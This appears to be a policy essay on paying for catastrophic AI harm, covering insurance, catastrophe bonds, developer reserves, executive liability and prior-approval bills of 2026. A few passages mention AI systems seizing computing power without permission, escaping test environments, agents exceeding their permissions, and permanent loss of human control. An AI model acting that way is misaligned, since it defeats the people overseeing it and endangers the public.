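Insurers are far from offering $2 billion of catastrophe cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026 carried by the Hindustan Times. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover such risks.

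Insurance for AI developers seems to be limited by supply, not demand. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He benefits if people think AI insurance is scarce, but the broker Marsh, which buys insurance for companies, also says there is too little capacity.

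Insurers are wary partly because AI could cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims, or $100 million, in a typical year. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to build up across different types of insurance.

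Many companies do not know whether they have cover for AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026, which large insurers such as AIG and Chubb can now use. Verisk is considering more exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, another broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards, and says it will advise its clients to look elsewhere for cover.

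Catastrophes are in a worse position. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

The small policies already impose some discipline. Insurers often test a model with simulated tasks before they cover its errors, which amounts to an outside audit. But a test that satisfies an insurer with $50 million at risk from a chatbot's mistakes reveals little about whether the model could help someone make a virus.

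David Sacks has suggested that insurance could strengthen the White House accord on AI safety. If a company's staff report a safety problem internally, he wrote, the insurer might in some cases refuse to cover directors who are personally sued over it. Directors would then have a strong reason to act on a warning, though lawsuits already give companies a reason not to put warnings in writing.

### Catastrophe bonds

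If insurers do not have enough capital, investors might supply it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company set up for the purpose, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the investors' money goes towards the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

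The money for victims would therefore be in place before the disaster and would not depend on the developer's survival. AI Frontiers suggests basing part of the fee on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so that safer companies pay less.

The amounts would be small at first. AI Frontiers assumes a 2% chance each year that investors lose their money. It adds four to six times that figure to reward them for taking an unfamiliar risk, which makes the total fee 10% to 14% of the amount covered. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if the law required developers to take part. The fee depends on the 2% figure, which is a guess.

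The condition for releasing the money is also hard to write. A court's finding that the developer was responsible would be an accurate condition, but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of computing power without permission, would release money quickly but might not match the harm. If a bond instead paid out when losses from AI across the industry passed a set total, nobody would need to identify the responsible company, but careful developers would share the cost of harm caused by careless ones.

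The bonds would discipline developers almost entirely through the safety index. If a better score cut a developer's fee from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year, far less than a delayed release would cost. An insurer could inspect the developer or demand safeguards, but bondholders would not. The index would therefore matter mostly as published information, which might influence customers and regulators more than the fee would influence the developer.

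Investors' refusal to buy the bonds might be the most useful signal. AI Frontiers points out that a refusal at a plausible price would suggest the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because the bonds would lose money just as their technology shares were falling.

### The state as the last insurer

No combination of these schemes comes close to covering a pandemic. According to Trout, the spare capital of all American property and liability insurers is about $1.1 trillion. That is about 7% of a $16 trillion loss, and insurers need that capital for every other risk they cover. The government would end up paying for much of the rest, or victims would go uncompensated.

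Trout has proposed that the government admit this and charge developers for it in advance. The government would insure the losses that private insurers will not cover, charge each developer according to its risk, and could spend the money on safety. The charge would work like a tax on dangerous activity. If a developer had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion disaster, a fair price would be about $1.6 billion a year. That is large enough to influence decisions, unlike the premium on a $2 billion policy.

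Governments have rarely managed to charge such prices. America's flood insurance programme has struggled to set its premiums high enough. Its terrorism programme does not try to match charges to risk, and collects them only after a loss. The fund that pays for oil spills raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. A charge for AI would also reward low estimates, as punitive damages would, because a company that persuaded the government its risk was 1 in 100,000 would pay only $160 million a year. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help set the price, but says they would need a lot of work first.

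The loss at which the government starts to pay matters as much as the price. As with Friedman's scheme, a government that pays only after the developer has run out of money leaves the developer's incentive unchanged. Some people in the industry want a government backstop for AI companies' liability, according to the Hindustan Times article. Suppose such a backstop began at $20 billion for a company that could pay $200 billion. If a cyberattack did $100 billion of harm, the company would lose $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and taxpayers would pay the other $80 billion.

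## The case for requiring developers to set money aside in proportion to assessed risk

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance could still set aside some of its own money to pay for harm before it releases a model. Legislators have long required something like this of mines, oil wells, landfills and nuclear reactors. Such requirements are called financial assurance, meaning that a firm must have money or a guarantee reserved to pay for harm before it acts. If the amount rose with the model's assessed danger, the rule would be the closest AI counterpart to bank capital, because owners who rated their model as more dangerous would have to commit more money.

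A bank lends out its capital along with its other funds, whereas a developer's reserve would stay outside the business, available to compensate victims.

### What mines, landfills and reactors must do

A coal company earns money while it digs but has to refill the hole afterwards, when the mine no longer brings in income and the company may be bankrupt. Since 1977 American law has therefore required coal companies to post a bond before they start, large enough for the government to hire someone else to finish the job. Landfill owners must show that they can pay for closing the site and monitoring it for decades. Reactor owners typically pay into a trust fund during the plant's working life, so that the money for dismantling it is available when electricity sales stop.

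Regulators usually accept several forms of assurance.

| Form | How it works | Who pays if the firm fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | The firm hands money to an independent trustee | The trust | Ties up cash, and falls short if the firm fails before filling it |
| Surety bond | A surety company promises to pay up to a set amount, and the firm must repay it | The surety company | The surety may refuse to renew when the firm weakens |
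| Letter of credit | A bank promises to pay the regulator on demand, and the firm must repay it | The bank | Uses up the firm's ability to borrow |
| Self-guarantee | The firm passes a financial test and promises to pay | Nobody | The promise fails along with the firm |

Unlike an insurer, a surety company expects the firm to repay it for any claims, so it studies the firm's credit and often asks for collateral. It has little reason to ask how well the firm runs the mine, unless bad work would bankrupt the firm.

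The self-guarantee is the cheapest form because the firm hands nothing over, but it failed badly when coal prices fell. Alpha Natural Resources, one of America's largest coal producers, went bankrupt in 2015 having guaranteed about $411 million of its own cleanup in Wyoming. The state settled for a priority claim of $61 million while the company reorganised. Arch Coal and Peabody, which had also guaranteed much of their own cleanup, went bankrupt within the next year. Other guarantees eventually replaced the self-guarantees, so Wyoming did not have to clean up the mines with only $61 million, but during the bankruptcies it relied on firms that could not have paid. Trout would ban captive insurers for AI developers because they never challenge their parent's view of its risk, and a self-guarantee has the same flaw.

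These rules mostly cover costs that a firm is certain to face and an engineer can estimate. An AI catastrophe may never happen and could cost more than any firm owns. Some rules cover accidents, but for modest sums. The operator of an American hazardous-waste site, for example, must be able to pay $1 million for each sudden accident. The precedents are therefore more useful for deciding how to keep the money safe than how much to require.

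### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares two ways of dealing with people who could not pay for the harm they might do. The state can allow an activity only to people who own at least a set amount of assets, or it can require everyone who takes part to have insurance and assets that together reach that amount, as most such laws do.

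A minimum asset rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would have taken the least care and gone ahead too readily. It does not make anyone more careful, and it also keeps out some people whose activity would have been worth its risks. Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because people who own almost enough to pay for that harm in full behave almost perfectly. Admitting them makes society almost no worse off, and some of them bring real benefits.

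Insurance can improve care if the insurer can see how careful its customer is, as in the example of the chemical company. Shavell proves that when insurers can see this, the best insurance rule beats the best asset rule. The state can set the required cover so that its premium equals the old asset minimum. This shuts out the same people as before, but the rest take more care.

If the insurer cannot see how careful its customers are, either rule may be better. Shavell gives an example of each.

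In the first example, an activity has a 10% chance of doing 100 of harm, however careful people are. The expected harm is therefore 10. A third of people would gain 15 from the activity and the rest would gain 5, so only the first group should go ahead. Requiring people to own at least 50 deters the second group, but it also excludes anyone in the first group who owns less than that. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 costs 10, so anyone who owns at least 10 can take part, and only people who would gain 15 will want to.

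In the other example, a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. People own either 20 or 50. Someone with 50 to lose takes the precaution because it cuts their expected loss by 2.50, while someone with 20 does not. An asset minimum of 50 therefore admits only people who take the precaution. Compulsory insurance admits people who don't take it, unless the required amount is high enough to keep them out. In that case, premiums leave the richer people with less than 46.34 to lose, so the precaution saves them less than 2.32 and they stop taking it. The margins are tiny, so the example shows only that insurance can do worse than an asset minimum, not that it usually does.

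Shavell expects firms to differ from individuals because a firm can borrow against the profit it expects, so a premium should not shut out a worthwhile business. Firms can also raise more money from investors, which makes a high asset minimum less harmful to society. OpenAI, worth $1.25 trillion in November, could raise $50 billion by selling a stake of about 4%, but a start-up worth $10 billion could not raise that much.

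A minimum may wrongly exclude firms like that start-up. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models already tends towards monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little. A large reserve would add to those barriers. They also note that a concentrated market could be safer, since companies under less pressure may release models less hastily. They expect intense competition among less capable models, which is a reason to exempt those models. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, offers a possible dividing line. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

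The theory does not settle how large the minimum should be. In Shavell's model, care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study the case where care changes only the size, and find that it could be best to ban everyone who cannot pay in full. AI developers can affect both chance and size, since a company that monitors how people use its model may prevent some attacks and cut others short. No company could pay for a $16 trillion pandemic, so applying Kim and Koh's result strictly would mean banning every developer.

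A minimum of $50 billion would have little effect on how careful Anthropic is, because the company has roughly four times that much and would already meet it. A requirement can influence a rich developer only if it costs the developer money, and costs less when the developer becomes safer.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an illustration with invented figures, not a published proposal. It requires each large developer to keep a reserve of

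Reserve = M × (B + 20 × E).

B is a base amount of $10 billion, which every covered developer must set aside regardless of how it assesses its own model. It serves the same purpose as Shavell's asset minimum.

E is the expected harm in a year. The developer lists the disasters its model could contribute to, multiplies the probability of each by the damage it would do, and adds up the results.

The factor of 20 comes from what the reserve costs. The developer does not lose the money, which earns interest in safe government bonds and comes back if nothing goes wrong. But its investors expect a higher return than safe bonds pay. If the gap is 5 percentage points, every $20 in the reserve costs the developer $1 a year. A reserve of 20 times the expected harm therefore costs it exactly the expected harm each year. (A developer with a different gap would need a different factor, which is the same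 difficulty that regulators had with pre-commitment for banks.)

M is a multiplier, much like the one in the 1996 market-risk rules, and it starts at 1. Each year the developer forecasts things that outsiders can count, such as how often independent testers will get past its safeguards or its agents will exceed their permissions. M rises to 1.5 if the actual number is clearly higher than the forecast or if the developer has a serious incident, and to 2 if this happens again within three years.

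An independent trustee holds the money and may not lend it back to the developer or invest it in AI companies, whose shares would fall in the same disaster. The developer may replace part of the reserve with insurance or a letter of credit, but not with its own promise to pay. It gets money back a few years after withdrawing a model. If it has released a model's files for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model, so the reserve for that model stays in place longer.

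Keeping the money separate matters even for a company that could afford to pay. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims had to share the company's assets with its suppliers and got about $66 billion of the $200 billion they were owed. If $52 billion of the company's money had been in a trust for victims, they would have received that first and then a share of the rest, or about $92 billion in total.

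Victims should be paid without waiting for years of litigation. A panel of experts decides within 90 days how likely it is that the harm would not have happened without the developer's model, and releases money in proportion. If the panel thinks the chance is one in three, it pays a third of the losses, up to half of the reserve. Under ordinary civil law, the victims would get nothing at those odds. A court can later order more or require the victims' insurers to repay some of the money.

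### One developer, two assessments

Suppose a developer lists two disasters, a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage and a pandemic that would cost $16 trillion. Its staff could defend a range of probabilities for each. The table compares a candid assessment, which uses the figures they think most likely, with an optimistic one.

| | Candid | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the cyberattack each year | 0.5% | 0.1% |
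| Chance of the pandemic each year | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Expected harm from the cyberattack | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Expected harm from the pandemic | $1.6 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Total expected harm a year (E) | $2.1 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Reserve, with a multiplier of 1 | $52 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Yearly cost of keeping the reserve | $2.6 billion | $0.76 billion |

The scheme works well when developers report their risk honestly. Suppose a new safeguard would halve the risk of the pandemic and cost $500 million a year. The developer's reserve would fall by $16 billion, saving it $800 million a year, so it would buy the safeguard. Without the scheme, a developer with $200 billion of payable assets would save only about $10 million a year in expected damages and would not buy it.

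But the optimistic figures cut the reserve by 71% and save the developer $1.84 billion a year, more than a week of Anthropic's third-quarter sales, without making anyone safer. The trustee and the regulator would see the same smaller number whether the developer had reduced the danger or only its estimate of the danger. Bank supervisors have the same problem when a bank lowers its risk weights, and German banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

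Developers that understated their risk would be less likely than banks to be found out. A decade would pass without the pandemic 99.9% of the time if its true probability were 1 in 10,000 a year, and 99.99% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000, so experience would almost never show which estimate was right.

The multiplier helps less with AI developers than with trading desks. A bank that lowered its value-at-risk by 19% could lose most of the gain to a multiplier that rose by up to a third. For an AI developer, the multiplier would have to rise above 3.4 to make the optimistic reserve as large as the candid one. The multiplier also depends on forecasts of minor failures, which a developer could predict accurately while being far too optimistic about pandemics.

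### Bringing in an outside assessor

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to estimate the risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The organisation would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That rule gives it a good reason to put its doubts in writing, which a developer's own lawyers might discourage.

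The developer would still choose and pay its assessor. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the fee does not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator can still have a stake in the result, because a dissatisfied client may hire somebody else next year. Before 2008, credit rating agencies depended in the same way on the banks that paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many of their top ratings proved far too generous. A regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the assessors itself. Senate negotiators have discussed a more direct option, letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to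 commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

An independent assessor could also be wrong. It would depend on the developer for much of its information and might share the developer's optimism. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which does not require publishing the probability that the illustrative scheme would need.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests inputs that would be harder for a developer to manipulate. One is the computing power behind a model multiplied by scores for how independently it can act and how many users and systems it can affect. Another is the number of hours experts have spent trying to break the model, with less credit for testers who depend on the developer or have little access. In Mehta's example, an hour of testing with full access to the model's internals counts five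 times as much as an hour through an ordinary public connection. If the reserve were larger for a model that outsiders had barely tested, a developer could no longer save money by avoiding tests.

These measures show how far a model's failure could spread and how much anyone has looked for problems, but not how likely a disaster is, and Mehta does not claim that they do. If a developer made its model much safer without changing the model's size, independence or reach, its score on the first measure would barely improve.

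### Penalties for understating the risk

Another approach is to let the developer choose its own figure and penalize it if the figure is too low. If understatement saves a company $1.84 billion a year and has a one in ten chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $18.4 billion for each year of understatement to deter it. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking its transparency or assessment rules is at most $1 million per violation per day. One continuing violation would cost up to $365 million a year, about a fifth of what the optimistic developer saves, even if the government were certain to catch it.

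A regulator would also struggle to prove the offence, because neither a disaster nor its absence would prove an estimate of 1 in 100,000 false. It would be easier to prove that the developer told the regulator one thing and believed another. The law could require developers to submit the estimates they use for their own decisions, and punish any difference. Basel rules similarly require a bank's internal ratings to play a real part in its lending decisions. Even so, German banks charged interest rates that suggested they saw more risk than they reported.

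Staff would be the most likely source of evidence that a developer's reported risk differs from its private estimate. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That protection would make discovery more likely, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter dishonesty. But such a penalty has no effect on a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger. Some of the JPMorgan staff who halved their risk measure believed the old one was too high. The founders of an AI company may well be optimistic about the danger, because people who were more worried would be less likely to start one.

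### A floor that ignores the assessment

A minimum reserve limits the effect of a low risk estimate, whether the estimate comes from sincere optimism or deliberate understatement. Suppose the regulator requires at least $30 billion for any model that government testers judge able to help significantly with biological weapons. The optimistic developer's estimate then lowers its reserve by $22 billion instead of $36.8 billion.

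| Rule | Candid reserve, $ billion | Optimistic reserve, $ billion | Yearly gain from optimism, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own figures decide | 52 | 15.2 | 1.84 |
| The optimistic developer's multiplier doubles | 52 | 30.4 | 1.08 |
| An assessor closes half the gap in expected harm | 52 | 33.6 | 0.92 |
| A floor of $30 billion | 52 | 30 | 1.10 |
| A fixed charge of $52 billion | 52 | 52 | 0 |

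Only the fixed charge removes the whole gain from an optimistic assessment, but it also removes the reward for buying the safeguard. With a floor, a developer keeps some of that reward until its reserve falls to $30 billion, after which making the model safer saves it nothing. Regulators could halve the reward for optimism by using a factor of 10 instead of 20, but this would also halve the reward for real improvements. Basel's output floor involves the same trade-off for banks.

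For AI, the best arrangement is probably a high minimum reserve, with a small part that varies with assessed risk. A bank supervisor can eventually compare a predicted default rate with the real one, but there may never be evidence to test an AI developer's most important estimates. A reserve based mostly on capability, reach and outside testing would be crude, but a developer could not shrink it by revising its own estimates. Most of the remaining incentive to be careful would then have to come from other sources.

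### Putting executives' pay at stake

Even a well-designed reserve belongs to the company, and the people who write the assessment may not bear its loss. JPMorgan's shareholders lost $6.2 billion because of decisions by staff who owned little of that money. One way to make the people who decide share the loss is to hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if their judgment turns out badly. European Union rules already require banks to defer at least 40% of their senior staff's bonuses, generally for four years or more. The Swiss authorities cancelled some Credit Suisse bonuses after the rescue. A lower court found this unlawful in 2025, but the Federal Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in a decision published in October 2026.

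The conditions for losing the money matter more than the amount. Suppose a manager has $10 million of deferred pay and would earn a $1 million bonus if the company could report the optimistic figures. If she loses the deferred pay only when one of the two disasters happens, her expected loss is about $51,000 a year, even on the candid probabilities, so she has little reason to resist the optimistic figures. Suppose she also loses it if a later review finds that the assessment left out a danger her team knew about. If the review has a 20% chance of finding the omission, her expected loss from leaving the danger out is $2 million, twice the bonus. A candid manager would lose nothing in that review.

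A rule that cancelled pay after every incident would encourage staff to hide incidents. A better rule would cancel the pay of those who concealed a problem and protect those who reported it, even if they reported it late.

Anthropic's founders already have far more at stake in their shares than any deferral rule would add, but a rule could also put at risk some of the money they have taken out. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. If they had to keep half of that in trust for five years, $140 million of each founder's money would still be exposed after a disaster that wiped out the value of their remaining shares. The seven founders would together contribute about $1 billion. That would not compensate many victims, but losing it would matter to the founders.

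The company or an insurer could undo all this by promising to cover the loss. Shavell observes that forbidding people to insure themselves can make them more careful, because most people dislike large risks, and that the law already forbids insurance against criminal fines. An opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026 proposes that AI executives and directors who certified a model as safe without due care, or who overrode safety findings, should face liability that neither the company nor its insurers could pay for them. Companies might raise salaries, which would compensate executives for the risk on average, but an executive who certified a dangerous model would still lose the money.

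### Who has proposed a reserve for AI

The same article comes closest to proposing financial assurance for AI developers. It argues that the state grants limited liability on the understanding that someone insures, regulates or otherwise compensates for the harm a company does to others. Under its proposal, a developer would need a federal licence to sell shares to the public, and the licence would require "insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms". The article does not explain who would do the scaling, which is the hardest part. Anthropic went public the following month without any such condition. The article also accepts that money cannot compensate for an existential catastrophe, so it puts more weight on testing and the power to stop a release.

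Mehta borrows more directly from Basel, but the "buffers" in that paper are safety controls rather than reserves of money for victims. A developer with a riskier system would have to isolate it from networks, restrict the tools it could use, deploy it more slowly and undergo more audits. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot. It would also tighten controls across the industry when capabilities were advancing unusually fast, as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a credit boom. A money reserve could do the same by raising every developer's multiplier at once. The mutual insurer that Dattani and colleagues propose would also put developers' money at risk, but its members would share one another's losses.

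None of the main American bills of 2026 appears to require a reserve. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists frameworks, audits, incident reports, licensed assessors and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, but no bond, fund or insurance. Baker Botts describes similar duties in Anthropic's draft. The Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes without requiring them to show that they could pay.

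State legislators have also concentrated on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped them to reduce opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A requirement to hold billions of dollars in reserve would presumably meet more opposition than audits. New York State Senate bill S8828 places the office that oversees AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which already checks whether banks have enough capital and insurers have enough reserves. The bill requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which would give the office a basis for a charge if legislators ever required one.

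## The case that harm beyond payment needs approval beforehand

Fines, premiums and reserves all work by making a developer expect to lose money if its model does harm. For some dangers, governments instead set safety rules in advance and stop firms that do not meet them. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two methods and named four things that decide which one suits a danger: whether officials or firms know more about it, whether a firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

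### Shavell's four tests

Liability suits dangers that firms understand better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Most AI mistakes are of this kind, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong advice. Knowledge about catastrophes is more divided, because a developer knows what its model can do but intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to make a biological weapon. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government reviews and argues that outside testing firms cannot replace them because the firms lack the capacity and security clearances.

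The ability to pay points clearly towards safety rules. Anthropic's roughly $200 billion is 1.25% of a $16 trillion pandemic.

The developer's expected payment is lower still because attackers may hide which model they used and victims may be unable to prove that it made a difference. If only half of such claims succeeded, the developer would expect to pay about 0.6% of the harm.

Liability usually costs less to run than prior approval, because courts are needed only when somebody sues, while inspectors must be paid every year. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so an agency would have few to oversee. If it cost $500 million a year and five developers each posed an expected harm of $2.1 billion a year, as in the candid assessment earlier, cutting the total harm by 5% would cover its budget. The delays it caused would probably cost more than its salaries.

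Shavell thought existing law broadly followed these tests. It leaves ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulates many serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, courts would handle everyday AI errors and safety rules would cover catastrophic risks.

### When nobody is left to collect

After a pandemic, victims could sue the company responsible, and the company could go bankrupt. Some AI researchers also fear human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Extinction would leave no courts and nobody to compensate. Insurance against it could be priced at almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

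The people who run AI companies would die too if AI killed everyone, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they may give less weight to other people's lives than to their own. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and he still runs a company that builds it. He may believe that the world is safer with Anthropic competing to build AI, but the people who share the risk never agreed to it.

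In the October 2026 Common Dreams article that proposed personal liability for AI executives, the economist Jeffrey Sachs argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds, like limited liability itself, assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. He thinks the only tool that works for harm nobody can repair is regulation beforehand, with licences, independent tests and a legal power to stop. The licence he proposed for selling shares to the public has precedents. Congress has required electric utilities to get approval for the securities they issue, and it opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954 only under licence.

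Sachs's point about irreparable harm is stronger than his point about limited liability. Abolishing limited liability would not solve the problem, because Anthropic's shareholders could not pay $16 trillion either. A sale of shares is also an odd moment to intervene, because Anthropic built its models while it was private and a developer that never listed would escape the licence. Sachs wants to act then because he expects millions of investors to oppose any slowdown once pension and index funds own the shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

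A yearly government charge avoids part of the objection, because the developer pays it before any disaster. But a developer that pays can still go ahead, and the money could not reverse an extinction. People can reasonably want a limit on that risk rather than a charge for it.

Officials can also penalize a developer for releasing a model without permission while the developer can still pay, because they would notice an unapproved public release at once. If a release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, a developer with $200 billion would expect to pay only $20 million in damages. A $10 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would be 500 times as large.

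### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework stating that "self-assessment is not enough" and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous models. OpenAI had just proposed outside evaluators who could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The draft bill that Anthropic then showed to members of Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October, would work like this:

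1. The developer tests its models, and an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department reviews them periodically.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill tells the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge may do so only if a disaster is foreseeable and imminent, with over $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries at stake. The bill counts only disasters that involve a loss of control over the model, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

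No other federal agency could suspend a model. This power would not amount to licensing, because developers could release models without permission.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. An AI model that gives terrorists a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a $16 trillion pandemic causes $1.6 billion of expected harm a year, but a judge might never consider that pandemic imminent.

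Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports other obstacles. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm of a suspension to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that no provision requires the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably consider that anyway when deciding whether 50 people might die, but the wording still favours the developer. Evaluators could also certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. In its June framework, Anthropic had suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

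The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Lawsuits can therefore be used to seek prevention as well as compensation, and the draft could block some suits aimed at prevention.

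Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. He said the thresholds came from California law. He added that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and would require developers to report when a model escapes its test environment and reaches outside systems. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, including its limits on state law.

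### Proposals that make developers wait

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to prior approval. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine it for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

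*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies on permanent supervision. The government would set minimum safety standards for developers and could not lower the level of safety the standards provide. Its own staff would test the models, and a second team would examine each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. If the two sides disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they agreed.

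| | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Test the model and hire an evaluator | Give the NSA access and wait up to 60 days | Meet federal standards and admit government examiners |
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The NSA, by making recommendations that the developer must follow | Senior officials at once, then a court |
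| What happens if officials do nothing more | The model stays in use | The developer may release it after the deadline | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours |

Under Anthropic's draft, the public bears the risk while the government prepares its case, whereas under the other two the developer may bear the losses from waiting. Thezvi argues that officials should halt a model first and debate it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI would be permanent. That argument is good when the pause is short and the possible harm is huge.

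A 60-day wait would cost Anthropic less than its sales over that time, so under $12 billion, because it could keep selling older models. If the review led to changes that cut the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $16 billion. A cut of 0.01 points would be worth only $1.6 billion, and the delay might cost more than it saved, especially if it also held back useful medicine or research. In the earlier example of two rivals, each would gain $7 billion if both waited, but neither would wait alone. A rule that made every developer wait would also give both rivals that gain.

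### What officials know and what they stand to lose

Bank supervisors already had the power to approve risk models before banks used them, and German banks still underestimated defaults on the loans those models covered. Whoever approves AI models will depend on developers for information, as bank supervisors depended on banks. Requiring approval also gives developers a new reason to play down danger, since an alarming test result could block a release. AI supervisors would have an easier job in one respect, because they would examine a few companies instead of hundreds of models. Closer examination can help, as the European Central Bank's review of approved models did raise the banks' risk figures.

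Officials lose no money when they approve a dangerous model or block a useful one. Fear of blame probably makes them too cautious, because the public notices a disaster more readily than a medicine that arrived late. Political pressure can push them the other way, and AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. An insurer has a clearer reason to judge the risk correctly, but only up to the limit of its policy.

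Developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead. To guard against this, ARI would have the government conduct the examinations at first and keep a share of them permanently, even if private firms later do much of the work. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

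The US government sometimes acts quickly. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June, and that it restored access on 1 July. Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing that explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the June restrictions on Anthropic and a request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". ARI also complains that the administration does not specify its criteria. This helps explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved. It also weakens the case for leaving things as they are, since officials are already stopping models without published rules.

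### Money between inspections

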